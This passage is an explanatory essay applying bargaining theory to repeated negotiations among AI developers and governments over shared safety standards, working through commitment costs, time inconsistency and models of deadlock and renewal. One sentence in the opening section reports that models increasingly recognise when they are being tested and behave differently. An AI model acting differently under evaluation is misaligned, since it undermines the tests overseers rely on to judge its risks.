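# Costly commitments in repeated negotiation over shared AI safety standards

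## What are developers and regulators negotiating, and what does it mean to commit?

An AI safety standard sets out how developers test their most capable AI models for severe risks and what they do when a test reveals a danger. It is shared when several companies, or companies and governments, accept the same terms. Since 2023, the parties have set such terms at summits and in company policies, codes of practice and a few laws, and have revisited them about once a year. Each time, somebody has to promise something again, and keeping that promise takes money and time and limits their freedom to act.

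This situation partly fits bargaining theory, a branch of game theory that economists use to study parties who would all gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms. One strand covers what a party can gain by restricting its own later choices. Most of this work is not about AI, and applying it here first requires knowing what the parties are negotiating over and what counts as such a restriction.

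### What a standard contains

Testing takes two main forms. In a model evaluation, the developer measures how well a model does on a dangerous task, such as helping with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find its weaknesses. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out a pledge that the US government secured that July. Companies promised internal and external red-teaming that would cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities and a model's capacity to copy itself.

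A test result matters only if something follows from it, so developers set safety thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which they must add safeguards, delay or stop. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tabulated the thresholds of a dozen developers. OpenAI had two, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards and security controls in place for it. A model at "Critical" could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Unlike engineers in aviation or nuclear power, AI developers seldom put a number on the risk they will tolerate, so much of any negotiation is about wording.

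Safeguards include filters on what a model will answer, checks on who may use it, and protection of the model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Reporting covers what outsiders get to see. Developers commonly publish test results in a "system card" when they release a model. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further by requiring a company to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to its safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

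A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it measures severe risks and what it will do at each safety threshold. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks are similar in outline but differ in where the thresholds lie, how often the developer tests, and whether it would pause work on a dangerous model or delete the weights.

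### Why the terms keep coming back

Tests become less informative over time. Models now score so close to the maximum on many benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) that the scores no longer distinguish between them. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. If a threshold depends on such a test, the parties need a new test and have to agree on what its results mean.

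Other questions return because an earlier agreement left them open. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, points out that the seven companies behind the 2023 pledge did not say how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. Companies took up that question ten months later, at the AI summit in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged the remaining risk to be below their thresholds, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy it at all. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 signatories. Governments made a commitment too. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop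 shared risk thresholds.

Negotiators also plan for revision. The Seoul signatories may let their approaches "evolve" if they publicly explain why. A company that signs the EU code must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, and sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is inadequate. The White House reworded its own list, which first concerned "AI technology", within two months. The September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), concerned generative AI and added that responsibilities differ with a company's role.

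The latest text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leaves much to future meetings. Six companies signed it on September 29, 2026, and it is named after the term that President Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted, including an independent outside auditor. The companies did not name a common auditor or a single test method, as Business Standard reported in *US AI accord*, but agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

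A round is any occasion when the parties set or reset the terms of a shared standard. Some rounds involve many governments and others a single company. For example, Wildeford, who was at the Paris summit of February 2025, reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that several developers published their own frameworks there within days of one another.

| Date | Round | Who takes part | Main terms | Source |
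|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies | Red-teaming, information sharing, security for model weights, public reports | White House; Ee and O’Brien |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at the start | Thresholds for intolerable risk; a published framework by the next summit | AGORA; UK government |
| February 2025 (first ones from 2023) | Company frontier safety frameworks | Each developer for itself | Tests, thresholds and safeguards of the developer's choosing | Wildeford; Bengio and colleagues |
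| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that choose to sign | Framework, risk tiers, yearly reassessment, incident reports | Samwald and colleagues |
| By early 2026 | State law: California's SB 53 | Developers under the act | Transparency about safety frameworks, incident reports | Bengio and colleagues |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies and the US president | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Infosecurity Magazine |

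### Commitments and their look-alikes

A commitment is a step a party takes now that makes a later choice impossible or worse for itself. Suppose a developer signs a contract with an outside evaluator and must pay a fee if it cancels. The fee commits the developer to the evaluation, but only by the amount of the fee. A commitment is credible when others have reason to expect the party to keep it even when doing so hurts that party.

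A forecast doesn't commit a company to the outcome it predicts. Under the EU code, signatories commit to estimating when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The estimate itself isn't binding, and the drafters state that information about future developments is "subject to change". A company that forecast 2028 and reached the higher tier in 2026 would have made a forecasting error but wouldn't have broken a commitment.

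Intentions are hard to tell apart from commitments because people use the same words for both. In the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a signature signals a company's "intent to adhere" to the code. An intention alone doesn't make it harder for the company to change course later. But the signature commits the company to some degree because the Commission offers signatories streamlined compliance, which the company would presumably risk losing by abandoning the code.

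A threat concerns what one party will do to another, as when a minister warns companies that legislation will follow if they fail to police themselves. Carrying out the threat would use up parliamentary time and industry goodwill, so the companies may doubt it. It becomes a commitment only once the minister does something that ensures backing down would harm the minister. *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, from IANS, quotes the signatories of the 2026 accord as writing that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This wording doesn't threaten anyone, and no one would lose anything if no law followed.

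Many frameworks contain what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which depend on what the developer's own model can do. For example, a developer commits to adding stated safeguards if its model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. A conditional commitment, in the sense bargaining theorists need, instead binds only if *others* do a stated thing, such as adopting the same safeguard. A developer can make an if-then commitment alone, but making a conditional one always involves guessing what rivals will do.

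A commitment can also lapse, which means that it expires, is rewritten or ends by chance without anyone breaking it. The companies in the 2023 pledge intended it to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The pledge would have lapsed if such regulations had arrived.

### Four costs

The commitment cost is what a party gives up by making a commitment, whether or not it is later tested. The Seoul signatories had about nine months to write and publish a safety framework. Those that did spent staff time and revealed some of their plans to rivals, even if none of their models ever came near a threshold.

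Keeping a commitment involves expense when its terms require a developer to act. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out the models having crossed a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that these developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. A developer with no framework could have avoided that expense.

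The revoking cost is what a party pays if it backs down. For a voluntary pledge, Wildeford expects this to take the form of public outrage and government action, with a further risk in court: judges who assess negligence often look at what similar companies do, so a developer that drops a safeguard its peers retain hands an argument to anyone who sues it. He also concedes that a company can walk away with minimal immediate repercussions, and perhaps none if nobody is watching. The revoking cost of a pledge therefore depends a good deal on the attention of outsiders, which the company cannot fix in advance and which may well fade. (The record of compliance with government pledges is a separate matter, for later.)

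Renewal means making a lapsed commitment again, at a new commitment cost. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes close to an example. Before the Paris summit, the company restated its promises from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and reported its progress on them. Those promises had not lapsed, since no expiry date had passed, but the company still had to do the work of promising again to be seen as bound.

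These costs fall at different times. A developer deciding whether to make a promise has to count all of them. Once it has promised and the hard case has arrived, it has already borne the commitment cost and can't recover it, so it compares only the cost of keeping the promise with the cost of revoking it, including how each choice would affect its prospects in later rounds.

### How a sincere promise turns unattractive

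Suppose a developer promises in January to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold until safeguards are ready. The promise brings it contracts and goodwill worth 10. The developer estimates a one-in-five chance that a model will cross the threshold during the year, in which case the delay will cost 30. The expected cost is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than 10, so the promise is worth making and the developer intends to keep it.

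In October a model crosses the threshold. The developer already has the 10. Keeping the promise would now cost 30 and breaking it would cost, say, 12, so the developer breaks it. It foresaw all of this in January, and its views on safety may not have changed. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best when a party made it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

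In January, customers and governments who can do the same calculation will expect the developer to break its word in the hard case, and they may never offer the 10. With a revoking cost of 40, the developer would keep its word in October, others would believe it in January, and it would come out ahead by 4 on average. The developer can therefore gain from making itself easier to punish, which is why anyone would make a costly commitment at all.

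In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. By February 2025 it had dropped the promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford acknowledges that the change may have had merit. If circumstances really did change, this is only loosely a case of time inconsistency. Outsiders have trouble telling whether changed circumstances are the real reason, because a company that merely finds its promise burdensome can usually point to some change in the world.

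### Two developers and one testing standard

Suppose two developers, A and B, would each gain 100 units a year from a common testing standard, because customers and regulators would accept one set of results and neither developer would have to build every test alone. Samwald and colleagues note a saving of this kind when they recommend shared evaluation methods and infrastructure. Running the standard costs 100 units a year in total, because somebody has to build the tests, lend staff, open models to outside evaluators and accept later release dates. Together, the two developers are 100 units a year better off with the standard.

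Every year they must settle how to divide the burden. If A carries 40 and B carries 60, A's share of the gain is 60 and B's is 40. A larger share therefore means a lighter burden, and a developer with a share of 100 does none of the work.

This illustration holds the total fixed so that A and B disagree only about how to split it. Real standards can also raise or lower the total. A test that catches a dangerous flaw before release may be worth far more than the effort it takes, while a badly designed one burdens everyone and catches nothing. People outside the negotiation also have a stake, and A and B could divide the work fairly under a standard too weak to protect anyone. The participants also change in practice. Microsoft joined the pledges of 2023 and 2024, but its chief executive attended the 2026 White House meeting without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple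 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

What A will concede this year depends on how much it cares about next year. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round is worth now:

- With δ = 0.9, a gain of 50 next year is worth 45 today, and the same gain two years away is worth 40.5.
- With δ = 0.5, the two figures are 25 and 12.5.

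A gain of 50 every year without end, starting today, is worth 50/(1 − δ), which is 500 for the patient developer and 100 for the impatient one. Doubt that there will be a next round also lowers δ. A developer may have this doubt because it expects a law to replace the standard or thinks that the next generation of models will decide the market. Longer gaps between rounds lower δ too.

A strategy is a full plan of what to do in every situation that could arise. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Suppose A and B name their demands at the same moment. Each gets what it asked for if the demands add up to no more than 100. Otherwise there is no standard that year and both get nothing. If A asks for 60, B's best demand is 40, and if B asks for 40, A's best demand is 60, so that pair of demands is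 an equilibrium. Demands of 50 each are also an equilibrium, and so are demands of 90 and 10. An equilibrium therefore need not be fair, and this game has more than one.

When the parties meet year after year, the number of possible equilibria grows, because either side can make its behaviour depend on anything that has happened between them. Theorists often narrow them down by looking for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on the current situation and no party gains by departing from its strategy in any situation, including those that never arise. For A and B, the current situation would include any commitment still in force and the status quo, meaning the terms that apply in a round if nobody makes a new commitment. B can ask for more this year because A's commitment has lapsed, but not because A behaved badly three years ago, unless that episode left something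 that still matters, such as a fine A is still paying. Developers and ministers do hold grudges and rely on reputations, so the assumption fits them poorly, but it isolates what costly commitments do when nobody can enforce them by responding to past behaviour.

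## How does a promise that is costly to break change a single negotiation?

When A and B name their demands at the same time, any division that adds up to 100 can be an equilibrium. Each would rather accept a poor share than have no standard, and each knows this about the other, so neither has an obvious reason to give way. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that tactics settle such cases, and that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom of choice, as long as the other side sees this happen and nobody can easily undo it.

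One of his examples is a wage negotiation. A union plans to insist on $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, union officials persuade the members that management can afford $2, and perhaps even that a negotiator who gets much less must be incompetent. The officials now can't accept $1.60 even if they want to, because they would lose control of the members or lose their own posts. Management faces a strike that the officials can't prevent. By giving up some of their authority to settle, the officials have improved their chance of getting $2.

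In an example from Schelling, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A penalty is therefore binding only if the person entitled to collect it won't waive it. A developer that would owe an evaluator a cancellation fee might get out of it cheaply if the evaluator hopes for more work from the same developer.

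In a negotiation over testing, A could tell its staff, investors and the press that it will do no more than 40 of the 100 units of work, and its chief executive could stake their own reputation on that figure. Schelling points out that a pledge of reputation works only if outsiders can observe both the opening demand and the final terms. The tactic is weaker here because outsiders often can't tell how much testing each developer does. It can also be used for any demand, good or bad, so a developer could commit to refusing outside evaluators as firmly as to insisting on them.

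### Uncertain revoking costs

Schelling knew that the tactic could backfire. Suppose two parties bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer once signed. Both may sign before receiving the other's letter. If their demands clash, neither can retreat, and they lose a deal that both wanted.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, built a formal model of this danger. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, describes its two stages. Each party first announces a demand. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each party then decides whether to hold out or back down and accept the other's offer. Backing down carries a revoking cost, and a party learns its own cost only after it makes its demand.

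An example with invented numbers shows why the parties might take the risk. A and B have both asked for 80. Each has a 70% chance of finding that backing down would be ruinous and a 30% chance of finding that it would carry no penalty. If both back down, they split the gain equally.

- A party that can back down for free expects 0.3 × 80 = 24 from holding out. From backing down it expects 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29, so it backs down.
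- A party that can't back down gets 80 if the other gives way and nothing otherwise, which is worth 24 on average.
- Before either learns its cost, each therefore expects 0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 29 = 25.5.

If B is going to ask for 80, A could avoid a clash by asking for 20. But A does better by also asking for 80, which gives A 25.5 on average even though the two then deadlock 49% of the time. Demands of 50 each would also be an equilibrium in this example, so deadlock is possible but not inevitable.

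The outcome also depends on whether the two parties' costs move together. In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta studied a version in which both sides learn the costs of revoking their commitments before deciding whether to back down. He found no deadlock in equilibrium when both sides faced the same cost, drawn from a continuous range. Two developers that answer to the same press and courts are presumably closer to this case than developers in rival countries.

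### Known revoking costs

*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) assumes that both parties know from the start each side's revoking cost, which is the cost of backing down from a demand. This cost rises the further a party retreats. If the demands clash, the parties settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of their net gains. Muthoo proved that, under certain assumptions about the cost functions, the game has exactly one equilibrium. He also showed that a party's share strictly rises with its marginal revoking cost, the extra cost of each further unit it concedes.

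The size of the effect is easiest to see when the marginal cost is constant. Let A pay kA for every unit it falls short of its demand, and let B pay kB. Write the whole gain as 1, the demands as zA and zB, and A's final share as x. After a clash, the net gains are:

- for A, x − kA(zA − x)
- for B, (1 − x) − kB(zB − (1 − x))

Moving a small amount of the gain from B to A raises A's net gain by 1 + kA per unit, because A receives the unit and also avoids a penalty of kA. It lowers B's net gain by 1 + kB per unit. The product of the two net gains is largest when a small transfer changes both by the same percentage, in opposite directions, so the ratio of A's net gain to B's must be (1 + kA) to (1 + kB).

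In equilibrium the demands add up to exactly 1. Nobody backs down, and each party's net gain is simply its share. If A's share were below that ratio, A could ask for slightly more, and the bargaining after the clash would give A all of it. If A's share were above the ratio, B could do the same. The only stable division is therefore x/(1 − x) = (1 + kA)/(1 + kB), which gives

x = (1 + kA)/(2 + kA + kB).

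This agrees with Muthoo's general result, since x rises whenever kA rises.

Now take kA = 3 and kB = 1. A loses 4 in total for each unit it concedes, and B loses 2. The formula gives A 4/6 of the 100 units, or about 67. If the parties had been about to settle on 50 each, A could have raised its demand to 60 and received all 60, because the bargaining after the clash favours the party that would lose more by retreating. But A would do worse by demanding too much. If B asks for its equilibrium share of 33 and A asks for 80, A gets about 72 but loses 25 in revoking costs, which leaves it with 47. Had A asked for 67, it would have kept all 67.

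If B also raises its revoking cost to 3, the split returns to 50–50. Two developers that both make it harder to back down can therefore cancel out each other's advantage. Because neither backs down in equilibrium, neither incurs a revoking cost, so an observer who counted only the penalties companies had incurred might wrongly conclude that penalties don't matter.

In Muthoo's set-up, the parties can keep bargaining after their demands clash. Dutta reports that Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) modelled this stage explicitly for constant marginal costs, with the parties taking turns to make offers. They found that the parties avoid all waste only in the limit as their discount factors approach 1. The formula therefore suits patient negotiators who can exchange offers quickly, and probably fits a summit with a fixed closing date less well.

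### When making the commitment costs something

The commitments discussed so far are free to make and costly only to break. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) examined irrevocable commitments that cost a small amount to make in *Disagreement and Authority*, a working paper that preceded their 2008 article on the subject. In the only symmetric equilibrium, the parties fail to agree with high probability. In the other two equilibria, one party gets everything.

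Even a small cost of committing can undo an even split. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. If commitments are free, each can commit to 50 and keep to that split. But if committing costs 2 units and B has committed to 50, A can save the 2 units by staying flexible and accepting the 50 that remains. Once B expects A to stay flexible, B may as well commit to taking all 100. The even split no longer holds, and each party is left with two sensible plans, committing to everything or waiting.

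A simple version of the game shows how often they clash. Two flexible parties split the gain 50–50, a committed party takes all 100 from a flexible one, and two committed parties get nothing. Committing therefore gains a party 50 if the other waits and nothing if the other commits. In the symmetric equilibrium each party is indifferent between committing and waiting, so the chance that the other waits, multiplied by 50, must equal the commitment cost:

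| Commitment cost | Chance that each party commits | Chance of deadlock | What each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 2 |
| 10 | 80% | 64% | 10 |
| 25 | 50% | 25% | 25 |

The cheaper the commitment, the more often the parties deadlock. A high commitment cost protects them because it discourages both from trying.

Commitment attempts that sometimes fail make things worse in another way. Suppose each attempt succeeds 80% of the time and a party whose attempt fails remains flexible. In the same simple game, as long as an attempt costs less than 8 units, each party does better by trying to commit, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore try, and they deadlock 64% of the time. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022), a survey of this literature, reports as its key finding that costly commitments with uncertain success may unavoidably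 lead to inefficiency.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to make more promises, but it applies only loosely to AI safety. Safety promises are rarely irrevocable. Developers can also usually see what their rivals have announced, and a developer that knows its rival won't move would rather accept the rival's terms than have no deal. The risk of deadlock is greatest when announcements come close together, as they did around the Paris summit. Even then, the developers' frameworks made few demands on anyone but the companies that wrote them.

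### Why an extreme demand can backfire

When commitments are irrevocable, a party does best to demand everything. Dutta showed that this changes when a party can still back down at a cost. Like Muthoo, he assumed that the costs of revoking are known, but he allowed no further bargaining after demands clash. Each party then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer, and if both stick, both get nothing.

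If kA = 3 and kB = 1 again, and A asks for 85 and B for 15, B can do better by raising its demand to 33. The two demands then exceed the total by 18 units. If B backed down, it would get 15 and lose 18, so it would rather have no deal. If A backed down, it would get 67 and lose 54, which still leaves 13, so A gives way and B gets 33. This works because A asked for so much that B had almost nothing to lose from a deadlock, while A still had plenty to lose.

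For constant marginal costs, Dutta proved that B's share divided by A's must lie between kB/(1 + kA) and (1 + kB)/kA. If A's cost is 3 and B's is 1, A gets between 60% and 80% of the gain. Muthoo's model gives A two thirds, which is within this range, and his linear formula always gives a share within Dutta's bounds. If both costs are ten times as high, the range narrows to between about 73% and 76%. As the costs rise further in the same ratio, A's share approaches 75%, which is a division in proportion to the parties' revoking costs.

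The two models predict an effect in the same direction but differ in how exact the prediction can be. If kA and kB stood for the reputational damage that two AI developers would suffer, nobody could measure them well enough to tell 67 from 75. It would be more reasonable to rely on the general result that the party with more to lose from backing down gets more, until its demand leaves the other side with nothing worth protecting.

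### Paying now, later or in instalments

A party that wants to be believed can accept different kinds of cost. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two of them in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government sinks costs when it pays for something up front, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to bear a cost later if it backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters will hold it to. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

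Only tied hands correspond to kA in the bargaining models. Sunk costs don't change what A will do next, unless they also make the promise cheaper to keep, as a finished testing facility would. But if B doesn't know how much A cares about safety, it can learn something from A's sunk costs, because an indifferent company wouldn't have spent so much. This can't happen in Muthoo's and Dutta's models, where each party already knows the other's payoffs.

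Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They explain that policymakers can send a credible signal by making pledges that will hurt them politically, reputationally or financially if they back down. They also describe instalment costs, which a party keeps incurring over time and can't recover. Their example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic lost more potential business the longer it waited.

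The same distinctions apply to steps that developers have taken or promised in negotiations over AI standards:

| Step | Main type of cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework after the Seoul summit | Sunk | The company can't recover the staff time, whatever it does later |
| OpenAI's published rule that it must halt development at "Critical" | Tied hands | The company would lose trust if it visibly ignored the rule |
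| Signing the EU code | Tied hands | A company that abandoned the code would presumably lose streamlined compliance |
| Anthropic's delay of Claude | Instalments | Each further week of waiting meant more lost business |
| Accepting an outside auditor under the 2026 White House accord | Instalments | The company must keep giving the auditor time and access |

Most real steps combine several types. A company that signs the EU code also takes on yearly reassessments, which are instalments. Having an auditor also ties the company's hands a little, because dismissing the auditor in public would damage its reputation. Instalments have a particular weakness as commitments, because a company can stop making them at any time. Without some penalty for stopping, outsiders learn from past instalments only that the company has been willing to make them so far.

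CSET warns that signals can create tensions between transparency, privacy and security, and concedes that they can be noisy and confuse some audiences. A developer that published every detail of its red-teaming would make a later retreat easy to spot, but it might also help attackers find weaknesses.

### What a single round leaves out

In the one-off models, the parties cannot negotiate again after a failure. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, calls this an unrealistic feature of his own earlier model, in which discount factors also played no role. In his newer model, two parties that both refuse to back down make new demands in the next period. When revoking costs are very high and the parties would never jointly prefer a different arrangement, they agree at once, and their shares depend on their patience as well as their revoking costs.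 In some Markov perfect equilibria, agreement is instead delayed while both sides start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

One-off models also ignore a party's other negotiations. Schelling observed that a union that deals with many employers can stake its reputation on one negotiation, because a concession there would weaken its position in the others. An employer with only one plant and one union has no such reputation to stake. A large AI developer that answers to the EU, the UK and California is in the same situation as the union, and can reasonably say that it will have to give every regulator whatever it gives one of them.

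Even in Dutta's newer model, the bargaining ends at the first agreement. AI developers and governments negotiate again after they agree, and by then the costs that supported the old terms may have changed. The press may have lost interest, so a retreat that would have cost A 3 per unit now costs it 1. Or A's promise may have expired, so A must decide whether to make another costly promise, and B, which knew the end date, may have been waiting for it.

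## What happens when commitments lapse and must be made again?

B gains little by waiting for A's promise to expire if A can make the same promise again the next day. The outcome therefore depends on how long commitments last, how they end and what it costs to renew them. Economists have modelled commitments that fail at random, commitments that expire on a schedule, and commitments in groups where any one member can block a deal. None of these models is about AI. In all of them, a round is one attempt to reach agreement, and the parties meet again only if it fails.

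### Commitments that fail at random

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, modelled two parties who bargain without a deadline. Each can commit to an offer until a chance event ends the commitment, after which that party can commit again. In the model's only Markov perfect equilibrium outcome, both parties begin with demands that add up to more than there is to share, and they wait because neither can move. When one party's commitment ends, that party accepts the offer the other is still committed to. Economists call this a war of attrition, because waiting hurts both sides and each hopes the other will have to give way first.

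Suppose A has told its investors that no outside evaluator will ever see its model weights, while B has told its government that it won't join a standard unless outside evaluators can see them. They make no progress until something undoes one of these commitments. A's chief executive might resign, or a leak at an evaluator might discredit B's demand.

If A's commitment fails first, A could refuse B's offer and commit again, but B's commitment would still be in force, so A would be back to waiting. B therefore only has to offer A as much as A could expect from waiting again. If B's commitment is likely to fail within weeks, A loses little by waiting and will reject anything much below half. If B's commitment could last ten years, A will settle for far less. This explains Ellingsen and Miettinen's finding that the terms become more equal when commitments decay more quickly.

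A simplified version gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let both commitments last D years on average, let a party renew at once and for free, and let r be the yearly rate at which delay reduces the value of an agreement. The first of the two commitments fails after D/2 years on average, and either party is equally likely to be the one that yields. Each therefore expects half of the total, reduced for the delay, which comes to 1/(2 + rD). The party that yields gets exactly this share. With r = 10% and 100 units to divide:

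| Average life of a commitment | Party that yields | Party that holds out | Average delay | Joint value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48 | 52 | 6 months | 95 |
| 5 years | 40 | 60 | 2.5 years | 80 |
| 10 years | 33 | 67 | 5 years | 67 |

Longer-lasting commitments make the split more unequal and waste more of the gain. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that the more patient, more firmly committed and less risk-averse party gets more on average. A developer that has written its position into a long contract should therefore do better than a rival that has only stated its position in a speech.

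The model suits open-ended pledges, which last as long as someone is paying attention. It suits pledges with a published expiry date less well, because the other side knows exactly how long it has to wait.

### Commitments that expire after every round

Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, studied commitments that lapse on a schedule. Two parties take turns proposing a division. At the start of each round, both publicly and simultaneously commit to the smallest share they will accept. Committing has a small cost, m, for every unit a party demands, because a larger demand is harder to stick to. The commitments last only for that round, and if it fails, each party can make a new one. Miettinen and Perea give the example of delegates who receive instructions for one round of talks and, if it fails, go home for new ones. Ministries instruct the officials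 they send to summits in much the same way.

Without commitments, the proposer has the advantage, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982. The responder accepts anything at least as good as waiting, so the proposer offers exactly that much and keeps the rest. Miettinen and Perea found that short commitments give this advantage to the responder instead.

Suppose A and B negotiate for one round, in which A proposes and B responds. If they don't agree, each gets 50 units next year, which are worth 45 today at a discount factor of δ = 0.9.

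- Without commitments, A offers B 45 and keeps 55.
- With commitments, B commits to 55. A can get no more than 45 by letting the round fail, so it proposes 45 for itself and 55 for B.

A gains nothing by committing. It sees B's demand before it makes its proposal, and can then meet the demand or let the round fail. A could make the same offers without committing, and would save the cost. B does gain, because once A has made an offer, B can only accept or refuse, and an uncommitted B would accept 45. By committing to 55, B makes itself unable to accept less. It can't go any higher, since at 56 A would prefer a failed round. If m is 0.05, the commitment costs B 2.75 units and leaves it with 52.25, still well above 45. Miettinen and Perea assume that m is below 1 − δ, which is enough to make committing worthwhile for the responder whatever the fallback.

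With many possible rounds, the parties swap roles after each failure, so A, the current proposer, would be the responder next time. Let x be the responder's share. If the commitment cost is close to zero, A can expect x next round, which is worth δx now, and B can take everything above that. So x = 1 − δx, which gives the responder 1/(1 + δ) and the proposer δ/(1 + δ). These are Rubinstein's shares with the roles reversed. With δ = 0.9, the responder gets 0.526 and the proposer gets 0.474.

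The chance to renew commitments protects A. If the parties could commit only before the first round, A would have no such advantage to look forward to, and B could take 57 units instead of about 53. Raising the commitment cost to m = 0.05 increases B's share to almost 54, because A would have to pay for its own commitment next time and so gains less by waiting. But B pays 2.7 of those units for its commitment and ends up with about 51, while A gets 46, so both do worse than when commitments cost almost nothing.

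Agreement is immediate because B knows the least that A will accept and sets its demand to leave A exactly that much, and A knows B's demand before it proposes. Neither can gain from a failed round. Immediate agreement depends on both parties knowing in advance who will propose. Miettinen and Perea point out that if either might propose, both would have a reason to commit, and their demands could then clash. It also depends on the commitment ending with the round. If B's demand still bound it after a failed round, A could no longer count on its fallback, and B could ask for much more.

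Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested this logic with 288 students in Jena. Pairs had 12 euros to divide, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder got nothing. In theory, the responder should have committed to 10, but none did. The average commitment was about 6.4 euros, and the most common was an equal split. Many proposers committed too, although they had nothing to gain from it. The prediction of agreement was more accurate. In the late rounds, almost every pair that could commit reached a deal, while pairs that couldn't commit still failed fairly often. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the mild demands to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. The students' commitments were free and unbreakable, so the experiment tests the responder's advantage but not the effect of paying for renewals.

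### Three parties that must all agree

Shared AI standards usually involve more than two parties. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, modelled three or more, who go through the same steps in every round:

1. Each party names a minimum share that it must receive in return for its vote.
2. Each commitment holds with probability ρ and otherwise fails, independently of the rest. Everyone sees which ones have held.
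3. Chance selects one party to propose a division, and all of them vote.
4. If the proposal fails, all commitments lapse and the parties start again.

Miettinen and Vanberg say that a party whose commitment has failed has a loophole. In one of their examples, a government bases its position in climate talks on its emissions per person. New measurements then show that these emissions are higher than expected, which gives the government an excuse to concede more. Committing is free in their model, so the parties lose only through delay.

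Suppose three developers, A, B and C, must agree unanimously on how to share 100 units, with δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5. Each hopes to be the only one whose commitment holds, so each demands everything except what the other two would need to prefer a deal to another round. Another round is worth 27.3 to each developer, so each demands 45.5.

| Commitments that hold | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5% | No deal, since the demands total 136 |
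| Two | 37.5% | No deal, since 45.5 + 45.5 + 27.3 is more than 100 |
| One | 37.5% | Deal: 45.5 for the committed party, 27.3 for each of the others |
| None | 12.5% | Deal: 45.5 for the proposer, 27.3 for each of the others |

The negotiators reach agreement in half of all rounds, so they need two rounds on average. At the start, each expects 30.3 units, compared with 33.3 if they agreed immediately.

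No party can do better by changing its demand alone. To get a deal even when B's commitment also held, A would have to lower its demand to 100 − 45.5 − 27.3 = 27.3, which is only what it gets by waiting. If A demanded more than 45.5, the others would always prefer another round. The same argument applies for any ρ between 0 and 1 and any number of parties, so a unanimity rule always allows an equilibrium with delay.

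The parties might try to avoid this by each committing to a third. If all three commitments hold, they have a deal. If C's fails, C will accept 30, since a third of the total next round is worth 30 now, and the proposer keeps the extra 3.3. A may therefore be tempted to ask for 36.7 to get that extra amount for itself. Assume that A's own commitment holds:

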